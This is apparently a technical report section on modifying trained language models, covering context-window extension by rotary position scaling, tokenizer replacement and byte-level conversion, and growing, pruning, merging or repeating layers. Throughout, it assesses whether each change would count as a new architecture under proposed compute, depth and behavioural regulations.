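Position interpolation scales the new positions down to fit the old range. Extending the window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens gives a scale factor of *s* = 8, so the model divides every position by 8. It treats position 20,000 as 2,500 and position 20,001 as 2,500.125. All the angles now fall within the range that training covered, but neighbouring positions are harder to tell apart, because the fastest pair turns 7 degrees between them instead of 57. Dividing every θⱼ by 8 has the same effect, so an engineer can make the change with one number in a settings file.

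NTK-aware scaling, named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, protects the fast pairs by raising the base:

*b*′ = *b*·*s*^(*d*/(*d* − 2))

For *s* = 8 and *d* = 128, the base rises from 10,000 to about 82,700. The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest turns 8 times more slowly, and a pair in the middle turns 2.9 times more slowly.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) sorts the pairs by how many turns they make within the original window. In the Llama 2 example, it leaves the 21 pairs that make more than 32 turns unchanged, slows the 18 that make less than one turn by the full factor of 8, and slows the other 25 by an amount in between. It also multiplies the attention scores by (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², about 1.46 here, which lowered perplexity in tests. *LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary search to find a separate factor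 for each pair. It leaves the first few tokens of a text unscaled because they receive a lot of attention.

These methods are now history as records, but developers still use them. The table gives their results from 2023 and 2024.

| Method | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 1,000 steps | 2,048 to 32,768 tokens; perplexity on books 6.77 at full length, against 7.20 for the original at 2,048 |
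| NTK-aware, adjusted to text length | None | Perplexity on books 10.2 at twice the window and 23.3 at four times |
| YaRN | 600 steps | 4,096 to 131,072 tokens; score on general knowledge (MMLU) fell from 43.8 to 41.7 |
| LongRoPE | Up to 1,000 steps | About 2 million tokens; over 90% accuracy at finding a hidden number |

### Why some methods need no training

If the slow pairs stay within familiar angles and the fast pairs barely change, the existing weights still produce sensible scores. Ding and colleagues report that NTK-aware scaling can usually extend the window to four times its original length without training, and that their own method reached eight times. When they stretched Llama 2 to 64,000 tokens without training, perplexity was 72.5 with position interpolation, 4.15 with YaRN and 3.22 with the scaling factors they found by search. Training reduced these figures to 2.44, 2.42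 and 2.36, removing nearly all the difference between the methods.

Software can also adjust *s* as a text grows. Texts that fit the original window then produce exactly the same outputs as before, and the encoding changes only for longer texts. Another method, SelfExtend, keeps exact distances for nearby tokens but groups distant tokens so that each group shares a relative position. In an example from *LongEmbed* (2024), ten tokens get the relative positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6.

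Low perplexity makes untrained extension look better than it is. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, found that YaRN without training behaves much like cutting the text to the original window. The model still predicts the next word well, because that mostly depends on recent text, but it cannot retrieve a fact from further back. They argue that the attention heads that match content rely on the slow pairs, so slowing these pairs sends attention to the wrong tokens. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) adds that interpolation works when the connections in longer texts resemble stretched versions of those in the training data.

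Developers therefore still train after changing the position encoding. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 used YaRN, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 combined it with a higher base. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a dataset of about 117 billion tokens for extending the context window. The resulting model scored 0.994 out of 1 at finding one of several hidden items in 256,000 tokens.

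How well an extension works depends on the rest of the design. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data. The models differed in normalization, shared key-value heads, sliding windows and the length of the training texts. All were extended in the same way, with a changed base and training on 10 billion tokens of long text. Their scores on a test with 32,000-token inputs ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, although they had differed little on tests with short texts. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of extension than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. A regulator who froze a design would therefore also limit, perhaps unknowingly, how well developers could extend its context window.

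### Removing position encoding after training

DroPE, a method from Gelberg and colleagues, trains a model with rotary encoding, then removes the encoding entirely and briefly continues training at the original length. The model can still infer word order because the mask hides later tokens, so each position attends to a different number of earlier ones. Models trained without any encoding from the start learn more slowly, so the encoding is useful mainly as a temporary training aid.

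In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters trained on 14 billion tokens with the encoding and 2 billion without it, and matched the perplexity of a model that kept the encoding throughout. At twice the training length, it found the right item among several 41.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for untrained YaRN and 19.4% for NTK-aware scaling. For Llama 2 7B, 20 billion tokens of retraining raised the average score on three long-text tasks from 20.0 to 26.1, while NTK-aware scaling reached 21.9. These are clear gains over untrained methods, but the comparison leaves out models that also had long-text training.

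*Reversible Foundations* (2026) includes DroPE in a recipe for a sparse model with 120 billion parameters. The recipe removes the positional embeddings before the last phase of training, when the learning rate is low, so that the weights can still adapt. This change to the design leads to a second, because the recipe then adds QK-norm to keep training stable.

### Usable and advertised length

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) calls a context length "an input limit", because finding facts, combining them and reasoning over them can each fail at a different length. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Overall scores for the whole range were on average 24.3% lower than scores for inputs up to 128,000 tokens. The score fell 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell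 from 88.2 to 47.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85.0 to 49.7, but both scored about 98 at learning from examples in the prompt.

The scores average over all lengths, so results at a million tokens are probably worse than these figures. But the testers cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's advertised window, so part of the loss comes from short windows rather than exaggerated claims about their length. The study dates from May 2026 and does not cover the newest models.

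Models have much more trouble finding a fact in a long text when the question uses different words from the text. Eltahir, Obayd and colleagues (2026), in *Periscope*, cite a 2025 test in which 11 of 13 models with advertised windows of 128,000 tokens fell below half their short-text accuracy by 32,000 tokens. In their own test on questions about long documents, Qwen3.5-4B scored 41.9% with a window of 131,000 tokens, 41.6% with 262,000, and 39.2% when YaRN extended the window to a million.

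A larger window can still make a model more useful. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on long tasks. The larger window added 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. But *No Reset* (2026) found that keeping up to 900,000 tokens of history lowered the results of GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 4 to 15 points on sequences of programming tasks. The benefit seems to depend on whether old material helps with the current task or distracts from it.

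### Software that feeds the model in pieces

Engineers can also change the software that runs the model and leave its weights unchanged. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, keeps the latest 8,192 tokens at their true positions and stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in ordinary computer memory. When a question arrives, the software looks up its rare words and places the matching passages in 16,384 reserved slots within the trained range. With this method, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B found single hidden codes in at least 99 of 100 cases, in texts of up to a million tokens. On a broader test at 128,000 tokens, the Llama model scored 70.8, against 69.9 with full attention. The method works only when the question and the passage share words. When a question only described the passage, success fell from 95% near the question to between 0% and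 16% at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and full attention had the same weakness.

Eltahir and colleagues' software leaves the attention calculation unchanged. It splits a text into chunks, asks the model the same question about many overlapping selections of chunks, and then gives it only the most promising ones. With about 9,000 tokens in that final step, Qwen3.5-4B scored 41.9%, the same as with its best-performing context window.

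At the extreme, the model chooses which parts of the input to read. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes software that stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only a short description of the input, such as its length, and writes code that searches the text, cuts out pieces and sends them to further copies of a model. The code can then combine their answers. GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens was too small for a set of research questions with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents. With this software, and GPT-5-mini reading the pieces, GPT-5 answered 91.3% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $0.99 each.

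The software also helped with inputs that fit in the context window. On a task that requires comparing pairs of entries in a 32,000-token text, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.1 to 58.0, and to 76.0 when the copies could call further copies. However, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper calls led to redundant work and long delays. An ordinary coding agent that received the documents as a file scored 94.0% on the research questions, so handling long inputs does not depend on this particular software.

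### One number, no new weights, new tasks

Researchers describe the same kind of change in conflicting terms. Chen and colleagues say that position interpolation does not "modify the model architecture in any way". Peng and colleagues say the only part of the architecture they changed was the calculation of the frequencies. Gelberg and colleagues speak of retraining a model for "the new architecture". Researchers also classify the length of the training texts differently. Bertsch and colleagues list it among architectural decisions, while *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varies it as a training setting.

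| Change | Family | Graph | Shape | Full-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing positions by 8, or raising the base | Same | Same | Same, unless maximum length is a size | New |
| Removing rotary encoding | Same | New, unless drawn as a rotation by zero | As for graph | New |
| Recursive software around the model | Same | Same | Same | Same for the network, new for the whole service |

The graph definition has a loophole for DroPE. Setting every θⱼ to zero leaves each arrow where it is, which is the same as having no encoding, so a developer could present removing the encoding as an extreme case of interpolation. The shape definition gives a different answer for older models such as BERT, which learn a separate vector for each position. Extending their window adds rows to a table of weights, which changes the shape. The full-function definition covers every change to the encoding, but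 it would cover recursive software only if it applied to the whole service. It would then also count every new search tool as an architecture.

A whitelist would not restrict extensions that involve no training, since the draft agreement excludes methods that alter no weights. Most trained extensions would also be exempt because they use too little compute. Chen and colleagues' longest extension of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting attention scores, and training a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token on 10 billion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²¹. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a larger extension, in which developers doubled the window of a medical-records model to 16,384 tokens and kept the original frequencies. The further training took 1.98 × 10²² FLOP, so it would need approval even though only the recipe and the input limit had changed.

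A cap on opaque serial depth would barely restrict longer context windows. By Redwood Research's formula, extending the window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens raises the depth of the 32-layer model by 4%, from 2,464 to 2,560. Recursive software adds no opaque depth as long as the copies exchange readable text.

Rules based on training FLOP or parameters would not cover a change to the settings file. A behavioural rule could, if the company had to repeat its tests whenever it raised the input limit. The tests would need full-length inputs, as they would for converted attention. They would also have to include the software customers will use, because GPT-5 alone would have scored zero on the research questions.

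## Replacing the tokenizer or reading raw bytes

Developers state context windows and prices in tokens, so the tokenizer affects how much text fits in a window and how much a customer pays to process it. Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.7 a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6 and kept the price per token, but it updated the tokenizer, which can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. At that rate, a customer pays 35% more to send the same document, and a context window of the same size holds about a quarter less text.

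### Byte-pair encoding

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with a vocabulary of individual bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this many thousands of times. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

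Suppose the list contains the merges e + r, r + y and f + er, in that order. The word "ferry" then goes through these steps:

f e r r y → f er r y → f er ry → fer ry

If the list also contained fer + ry, the word would be a single token. Each merge adds one vocabulary entry, so a larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens for the same text.

Every entry needs its own row in the embedding table. At width 4,096, going from 32,000 to 128,000 entries adds

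(128,000 − 32,000) × 4,096 ≈ 393 million weights

and the same number again if the model has a separate output matrix. For the 6.4-billion-parameter model from the first section, that is about 12% more weights without any change to a layer. The input table takes almost no computation, because the software only looks up a row. The output matrix has to score every entry for every token the model writes, which is why models for phones tend to have small vocabularies.

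### New tokenizers for trained models

A trained model has no embedding row for a token it has never used. The simplest fix is to average the rows of the old pieces, so that a new token "ferry" starts halfway between "fer" and "ry". In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) instead trained a second network to predict the rows for any tokenizer. They gave Mistral-7B the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Without further training, its average score on five English tests fell from 76.9% to 73.0%. With the best simple rule, it fell to 55.6%. After a similar swap using that rule, the model could no longer solve any of the Python programming problems.

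A year later, *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) used the original model as a teacher for the version with the new tokenizer. The two versions split text differently, so the method compares the probabilities they give to the same stretch of text. If the original gives "fer" a probability of 0.4 and then "ry" 0.5, it gives "ferry" 0.2. If the new version has a single token for "ferry" and gives it 0.1, training pushes that number towards 0.2. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out that the teacher supplies only one number per stretch, which doesn't indicate how likely each of the new version's other tokens should be.

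The task is easier if the developer controls both tokenizers. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops, expanded the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter sparse model from about 65,000 entries to 128,000. The developers kept the tokenizer's existing merges and added more. Nearly all the old tokens kept their rows, and each new token's row started as the average of the rows for its old pieces. The swap lowered the model's average score on eight tests by 5.8 points. Training only the new rows, on 600 billion tokens, recovered 4.8 of those points. Training the whole model on another 400 billion tokens raised the average to 3.6 points above the original model's, although the extra training may account for that gain.

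Some tests did not detect serious damage. Smith and colleagues compared training all the rows in the first stage with training only the new ones. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was 61.3 either way. But when they trained all the rows, the score on a programming test was 1.8 instead of 43.9, and the model often repeated itself in loops. This is probably because the old rows drifted away from the frozen layers, which could not adapt.

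### Moving segmentation inside the network

A model can also read bytes directly. People sometimes call such models tokenizer-free, but they still need a fixed encoding of text as bytes, and the 256 possible byte values are their vocabulary. The main drawback is that a text has about four times as many bytes as tokens. Several designs therefore group bytes into patches inside the network and run the large transformer once per patch.

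The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), from Meta, places the boundaries according to how hard the next byte is to predict. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

summed over the possible next bytes. It is 0 if one byte is certain and 1 if two are equally likely. After "ferr" the next byte is almost certainly "y", so the patch continues, whereas almost anything can follow a space. A separate small model estimates these probabilities. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes and matched the performance of token-based models.

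Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, removed the separate model. In their design, H-Net, a small encoder first turns each byte into a vector. Two learned matrices then produce a query *q* from the current byte's vector and a key *k* from the previous one, and the network calculates a boundary score

*p*ₜ = ½(1 − cos(*q*ₜ, *k*ₜ₋₁))

If the two vectors point the same way, the score is 0 and the chunk continues. A score of 0.5 or more starts a new chunk. Backpropagation cannot work through a yes-or-no decision, so H-Net also blends neighbouring chunks when a boundary is uncertain, which lets training improve the boundaries along with the rest of the model.

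The learned chunks average 4.5 to 5 bytes, about as long as BPE tokens. Above a billion parameters, H-Net outperformed a token-based transformer given equal data and computation. A version that groups chunks into larger chunks matched a transformer twice its size. On a Chinese reasoning test, H-Net scored 66.3 and the transformer scored 59.9.

Both designs start from random weights. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead converted a finished model, Olmo 3 7B, and kept its transformer. They replaced the embedding and output parts with small recurrent networks that read and write bytes, and added a boundary predictor. How BPE divides text depends on what comes next, since "wor" may be a token in "worn" but not in "world", so the predictor reads one byte ahead when it divides a prompt. They first trained the new parts to imitate the old tokenizer, with the transformer frozen,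 then trained everything together.

A more radical conversion uses no patches. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cuts the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, which cover the 256 bytes plus special and reserved entries. The model already had rows for the bytes, because BPE starts from them. The cut removed about 2.5 billion weights but left the 64 layers as they were, so standard software still loads the model. Retraining it to work with bytes then took about 1,430 GPU-hours. The converted model writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed.

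The FLOP figures in the table are estimates that assume six operations per active weight for each token or byte. The scores come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Conversion | Further training | FLOP | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B to GPT-2's tokenizer | 0.8 billion tokens | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 76.9 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2's tokenizer | 0.6 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 59.3 | 58.6 |
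| Llama 3.2 3B to bytes | 0.6 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Liquid AI's model, 65,000 to 128,000 entries | 1 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²¹ | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B to bytes (Bolmo) | 49 billion tokens | 2 × 10²¹ | 55.3 (mathematics) | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B to bytes | 7.1 billion bytes | 10²¹ | 88.1 (Chinese exams) | 83.4 |

Bolmo compared better with Olmo 3 outside mathematics, scoring 65.5 against 66.3 on science questions and 40.7 against 39.5 on programming. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to continued training in general rather than to the use of bytes. BLT's 7-billion-parameter version scored only 15.7 on the same mathematics tests, but this is weak evidence about its design because its developers trained it from scratch on different data.

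Later training can also carry over to a converted model. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the weights of the base Olmo 3 from those of a version trained to follow instructions, then added the difference to Bolmo's transformer. Bolmo's score for following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9%. A regulator would still need to test whether refusals of dangerous requests transfer too.

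### Exact byte probabilities without retraining

A token-based model determines a probability for every text, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines such a model as a distribution over strings of characters. According to *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024), every token-based model has a byte-level counterpart that gives each text the same probability.

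The next-byte probabilities follow from a ratio:

P(*b* after *s*) = P(the text starts with *s* and then *b*) / P(the text starts with *s*)

Suppose a text ends in " wor" and only three tokens fit: " world" with probability 0.03, " work" with 0.05 and " worry" with 0.02. These probabilities add up to 0.1, so the next byte is "l" with probability 0.3, "k" with 0.5 and "r" with 0.2.

Tokenizing a prompt in the ordinary way can go badly wrong when the prompt ends mid-word. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 1B the prompt "Hello wor". The model gave "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because its training data never split "world" at that point. It gave " world" a higher probability, 0.03, after the shorter prompt "Hello".

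In a test by Hayase and colleagues, adding up the probabilities of every possible split of the text into tokens would take about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens of computation. Their method discards the splits that BPE could never produce, which leaves a small tree of candidates near the end of the text. It needed 24.24 tokens of computation on average, compared with 23.51 for ordinary use, but a user who wants text one byte at a time needs the extra computation at every byte. The result is exact except for any probability the model wrongly gives to the discarded splits.

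Byte probabilities also put the predictions of models with different vocabularies into a common form. Hayase and colleagues combine the predictions of such models, and *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses a related conversion to train a small Gemma model on the predictions of a Qwen model. This is good evidence that a tokenizer can work as an interface, like a file format that software can convert without changing the content.

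### Effects on spelling, arithmetic and languages

The interface view is limited because the network still calculates with token vectors. It receives "ferry" as two vectors and has to learn from its training data which letters they stand for. Converting the network to bytes changes this, but converting only its output does not. On CUTE, a test of spelling and character editing, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 84.0% without written reasoning, compared with 75.2% for the original. For swapping characters in Chinese text, the scores were 50.5% and 13.0%. With written reasoning, the CUTE scores were 91.2% and 89.4%, so reasoning can largely make up for the tokenizer. Bolmo gained more on character tests, rising from 56.0% to 75.1%, but its training included 75 million tokens of spelling exercises.

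Conversion also erased some knowledge. The original Qwen model picked the Chinese character that sounded the same as a given one 96.5% of the time, while the byte version did so 57.5% of the time. A Chinese character that had been one token became three bytes, and the model did not fully relearn the facts about that character.

Tokenization plausibly affects arithmetic too, but the case for this is weaker. BPE may split 1234 into "12" and "34" but 12345 into "123" and "45", so the same digit position can fall in different parts of a token. Reading bytes should remove this obstacle. However, after conversion, Zhang and colleagues' model fell from 96.4% to 96.0% on school mathematics without reasoning, and from 97.0% to 93.0% with reasoning. Bolmo's mathematics score also fell. These tests also require reading comprehension, and conversion changes much more than how digits are split, so the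 scores do not isolate the effect of digit splitting.

Replacing the tokenizer has its clearest practical effect on less-resourced languages. Liquid AI's larger vocabulary needs 2.4 times fewer tokens for Hindi, 2.6 times fewer for Vietnamese and 4 times fewer for Thai. The same context window therefore holds four times as much Thai, and the company estimates that the model writes it more than three times as fast. English becomes up to 9% slower because the output matrix is larger. Scores on a multiple-choice test rose by 11.6 points in Vietnamese and 7.6 in Hindi, but the company also trained on more text in those languages. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that adapting a tokenizer is a one-time effort for the developer, while a poor one adds delay and computation to every query.

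### When the tokenizer belongs to the model

A practical test is to keep the weights, change the tokenizer, and check whether the probability of any text changes. If none does, the tokenizer is only an interface. Renumbering the tokens and moving their rows in the weight matrices to match passes this test, as does calculating byte probabilities from a token model. Deleting vocabulary entries fails it. Zhang and colleagues' vocabulary cut made prediction much worse before any retraining, raising the number of bits needed to encode each byte of English from 0.59 to 4.43.

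By this test, nearly every tokenizer replacement that developers care about changes the model. Other parts of a model can also depend on the tokenizer. DeepSeek-V4's first layers choose experts by token identity, so new tokens would send the same text to different experts. The Engram module looks up stored vectors for short runs of tokens. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) calculates the lookup from the underlying bytes instead, so the same text maps to the same entry under any tokenizer. Engineers can therefore make a model less dependent on its tokenizer, but they have to design for it.

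H-Net uses learned matrices to set the boundaries in text, so its rule for dividing text is part of the weights. Two H-Nets trained on different data can therefore split "ferry" differently and still share an architecture under all four definitions, whereas two ordinary transformers that split it differently have different architectures under the strictest definition.

| Change | Family | Graph | Shape | Full-function |
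|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating byte probabilities from a token model | Same | Same | Same | Same for whole texts, new for prompts that end mid-word |
| New tokenizer with the same vocabulary size | Same | Same | Same | New |
| Larger or smaller vocabulary | Same | Same | New | New |
| Token embeddings to Bolmo's byte networks | Depends on the name | New | New | New |
| Different boundaries learned by two H-Nets | Same | Same | Same | Same |

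The graph definition does not cover the most drastic case, because Zhang and colleagues changed only the number of rows in two matrices. The shape definition covers that case, but it would also cover adding ten unused entries to the vocabulary. Only the full-function definition covers every replacement that changes the model, including one that leaves the vocabulary size unchanged.

MIRI's draft agreement lists tokenizer methods separately, but that would restrict little here, because all six conversions in the table fall below the 10²² FLOP at which a run needs approval. Liquid AI's conversion comes close to that threshold, and the company's next phase of training, on 2.4 trillion tokens, took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP and would need approval. An inspector would also have to decide whether BPE with new merges counts as a new method or as the old one with different data.

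A cap on opaque serial depth would allow these conversions, because vocabulary size barely affects depth and a byte model produces readable text at least as often as a token model. Liquid AI's new tokens got their meaning from ordinary text, unlike the invented tokens that Redwood Research counts as hidden reasoning. An inspector would therefore need to know how a developer had trained any new tokens.

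A behavioural rule would require new tests after a replacement, and the results would depend heavily on which tests were chosen. Before retraining, Liquid AI's swap lowered scores on the same multiple-choice test by 18.5 points in Arabic but only 2.6 in German. A company that retested only in German, or only with multiple-choice questions, could miss most of the damage.

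## Adding, removing and merging layers in a trained model

Developers can change the layers of a trained model by adding some, removing some, combining them with another model's, or running them several times. The old weights carry over, so these changes usually cost far less than training a new model.

### Growing a model

The idea comes from image recognition, where *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) turned a trained network into a larger one that computes the same function. To widen a layer, the developer copies a unit with its incoming weights and splits its outgoing weight between the copies. If a unit outputs 3 and its outgoing weight is 0.8, it contributes 2.4 to the next layer. Two copies with outgoing weights of 0.4 contribute 1.2 each, so the total stays the same. Identical copies would get identical gradients, so the developer adds a little noise to let them diverge,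 unless the training is already random enough. To deepen the network, the developer inserts a layer that returns its input unchanged.

In one test, researchers widened a network that had about 30% of the usual weights in most layers. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a full-sized network trained from random weights, and reached it sooner.

Transformers are easy to deepen because each part of a layer adds its output to the incoming vector. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) describes copying existing layers and setting the last matrix in each copy's attention and feed-forward parts to zero. The new layers then add nothing to the vector until training changes those matrices. According to *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025), developers who use this method train only the new layers.

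The Korean company Upstage gave up the exact match. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, took two copies of a 32-layer model, dropped the last 8 layers from one and the first 8 from the other, and joined them:

2 × (32 − 8) = 48 layers

Layers 9 to 24 therefore appear twice. Joining two complete copies would feed the output of layer 32 into layer 1, which was trained on very different input. The cut reduces this mismatch by having layer 24 feed layer 9 instead. The model's scores fell at first but recovered quickly with further training. It finally averaged 66.0 on six tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B, the model that supplied the weights. More than half of that gain came from school mathematics, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. The comparison doesn't include a 32-layer model with the same extra training, so it can't show how much the new layers contributed.

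A better choice of which layers to copy can avoid the initial drop. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) compared how much each layer of a Korean–English model changes its input, then copied layers from the middle of the network to bring the total to 48. The enlarged model scored about as well as the original before any further training.

Growth can also add new kinds of layer or begin during pre-training. *MIDUS* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the feed-forward parts of the copied layers with memory layers, which look up stored vectors. *UpLoop* (2026) starts with a quarter of the planned layers and grows the model twice. Each time, it copies the optimizer's running estimates along with the weights, so the new layers also receive part of the training recipe's state.

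### Cutting a model down

Pruning removes the least useful parts of a trained model. Distillation then trains what is left to imitate the original. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA ran 1,024 samples of text through a 15-billion-parameter model to find which attention heads, feed-forward units and other parts mattered most. They removed the rest, then used distillation to train the smaller model, Minitron, on 94 billion tokens.

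Minitron 8B scored 63.8 on MMLU, compared with 66.6 for the original model. An earlier NVIDIA model of about the same size scored 54.7 after training from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, forty times as many as Minitron 8B used. For a family of three models, the method reduces training compute by a factor of only 1.8, because the largest model still has to be trained first.

Narrowing a model usually does less damage than removing whole layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a later Minitron model, whose developers removed half the layers and then trained it on about 94 billion tokens. The pruned model kept 49% of the original's score on school mathematics and 34% on a programming test. Poorly chosen training data may explain some of these losses.

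Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested whether the weights a smaller model inherits matter, or only its design. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, cut it by half and retrained it on 50 billion. For comparison, they trained models with the same smaller designs from random weights. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests.

| What they removed | Pruned model | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
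|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Width | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights (Wanda method) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Inherited weights helped a great deal when training was short. A model trained from scratch on as many tokens as the whole pruning process used matched the pruned model if the pruning was coarse. The pruned model was still slightly better if the researchers had removed individual weights, which means setting them to zero and leaving the matrices the same size.

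Pruning also makes it harder to distinguish a new model from further training of an existing one. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models that Mistral made by repeatedly pruning and distilling one model, and calls the process "a form of continual pretraining of the parent model". If that description is right, the stricter limit that MIRI's draft agreement sets for further training would apply.

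The latest methods search for the smaller design automatically. *AutoCompress* (Liang, Taghibakhshi et al., 2026) gives each layer its own number and size of experts, within limits on memory and speed. As in DARTS, it selects among the options by gradient descent while the weights train. One 31.6-billion-parameter model contains about 2.4 × 10⁴² possible designs, too many for a regulator to approve one by one. *AutoCompress* also cut NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super from 120 to 74 billion parameters. After further training on 120 billion tokens, the smaller model averaged 54.7 on nine tests, compared with 57.6 before the cut. The work took about 64 hours on 128 GPUs.

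### Merging models

Merging combines trained models, usually without further training. The simplest way is to average the weights of two models with the same shape. Another is task arithmetic, which adds up the changes that separate training runs made to a shared starting model:

merged = base + Σ λᵢ(modelᵢ − base)

Here λᵢ sets how much of each change to include. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 after training on mathematics and 0.9 after training on code. The average of the two trained models is 1.15, while adding both changes in full gives 1.3. Minixhofer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to enable Bolmo to follow instructions.

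Averaging the weights of two models leaves the computation graph and all its dimensions unchanged, but it can produce a model that outperforms both. When Kim, Park and colleagues averaged two versions of SOLAR that had scored 64.1 and 64.8 on a test of school mathematics, the resulting model scored 66.6.

Other merges keep each layer's weights and change the path through the layers. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes an evolutionary search that can tune the mixing weights or choose the path. With 64 available layers and 60 places that can each hold one layer or stay empty, there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 10¹⁰⁹. The researchers therefore fix the order of the layers and search only over which ones to include. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats mixing weights and choosing a path as separate kinds of problem.

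People have also built such paths by hand. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes Goliath-120b, which a Hugging Face user made in 2023 from two versions of the 80-layer Llama 2 70B. It has 137 layers, taken alternately from each version in runs of about 16. The runs overlap, so after 16 layers of one model, the text's vectors go back to about the eighth layer of the other. Ng found its performance decent but not a breakthrough, and was surprised that it worked at all.

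### Running the same layers again

Goliath led Ng to try repeating the layers of a single model. Ng tested 3,240 ways of repeating a run of layers in the 80-layer Qwen2-72B, using quick questions about arithmetic and emotions. The best version ran layers 45 to 51 twice. In 2024, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B with this change topped a public leaderboard. Ng reports the gains as percentages of the old scores, which makes them look larger than they are. The model's average score rose from about 43.6 to 44.75, and its score on multistep reasoning rose from about 20.1 to 23.7. It got slightly worse at following instructions.

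Ng's model has 78 billion parameters if the file stores the repeated layers as copies, or 72 billion if the software loops back to the originals. Both versions give the same outputs unless someone trains them further, in which case the copies could change independently of the originals.

Simply repeating layers usually fails. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that running any block of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times lowered the model's score on a reasoning test, and every possible block was tried. Ng used a much larger model and picked the best of thousands of options, which may explain the better result.

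Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, reduce the damage by taking smaller steps. If *g* is the repeated block and *K* the number of passes, each pass computes

*x* ← (1 − 1/*K*)·*x* + (1/*K*)·*g*(*x*)

Suppose the block normally turns 10 into 12. A plain second pass might turn 12 into 14, a value the later layers were not trained to receive. With *K* = 2, the first pass turns 10 into 11 and the second turns 11 into about 12. Because the second pass starts from 11, it can correct the first, and any improvement comes from that correction.

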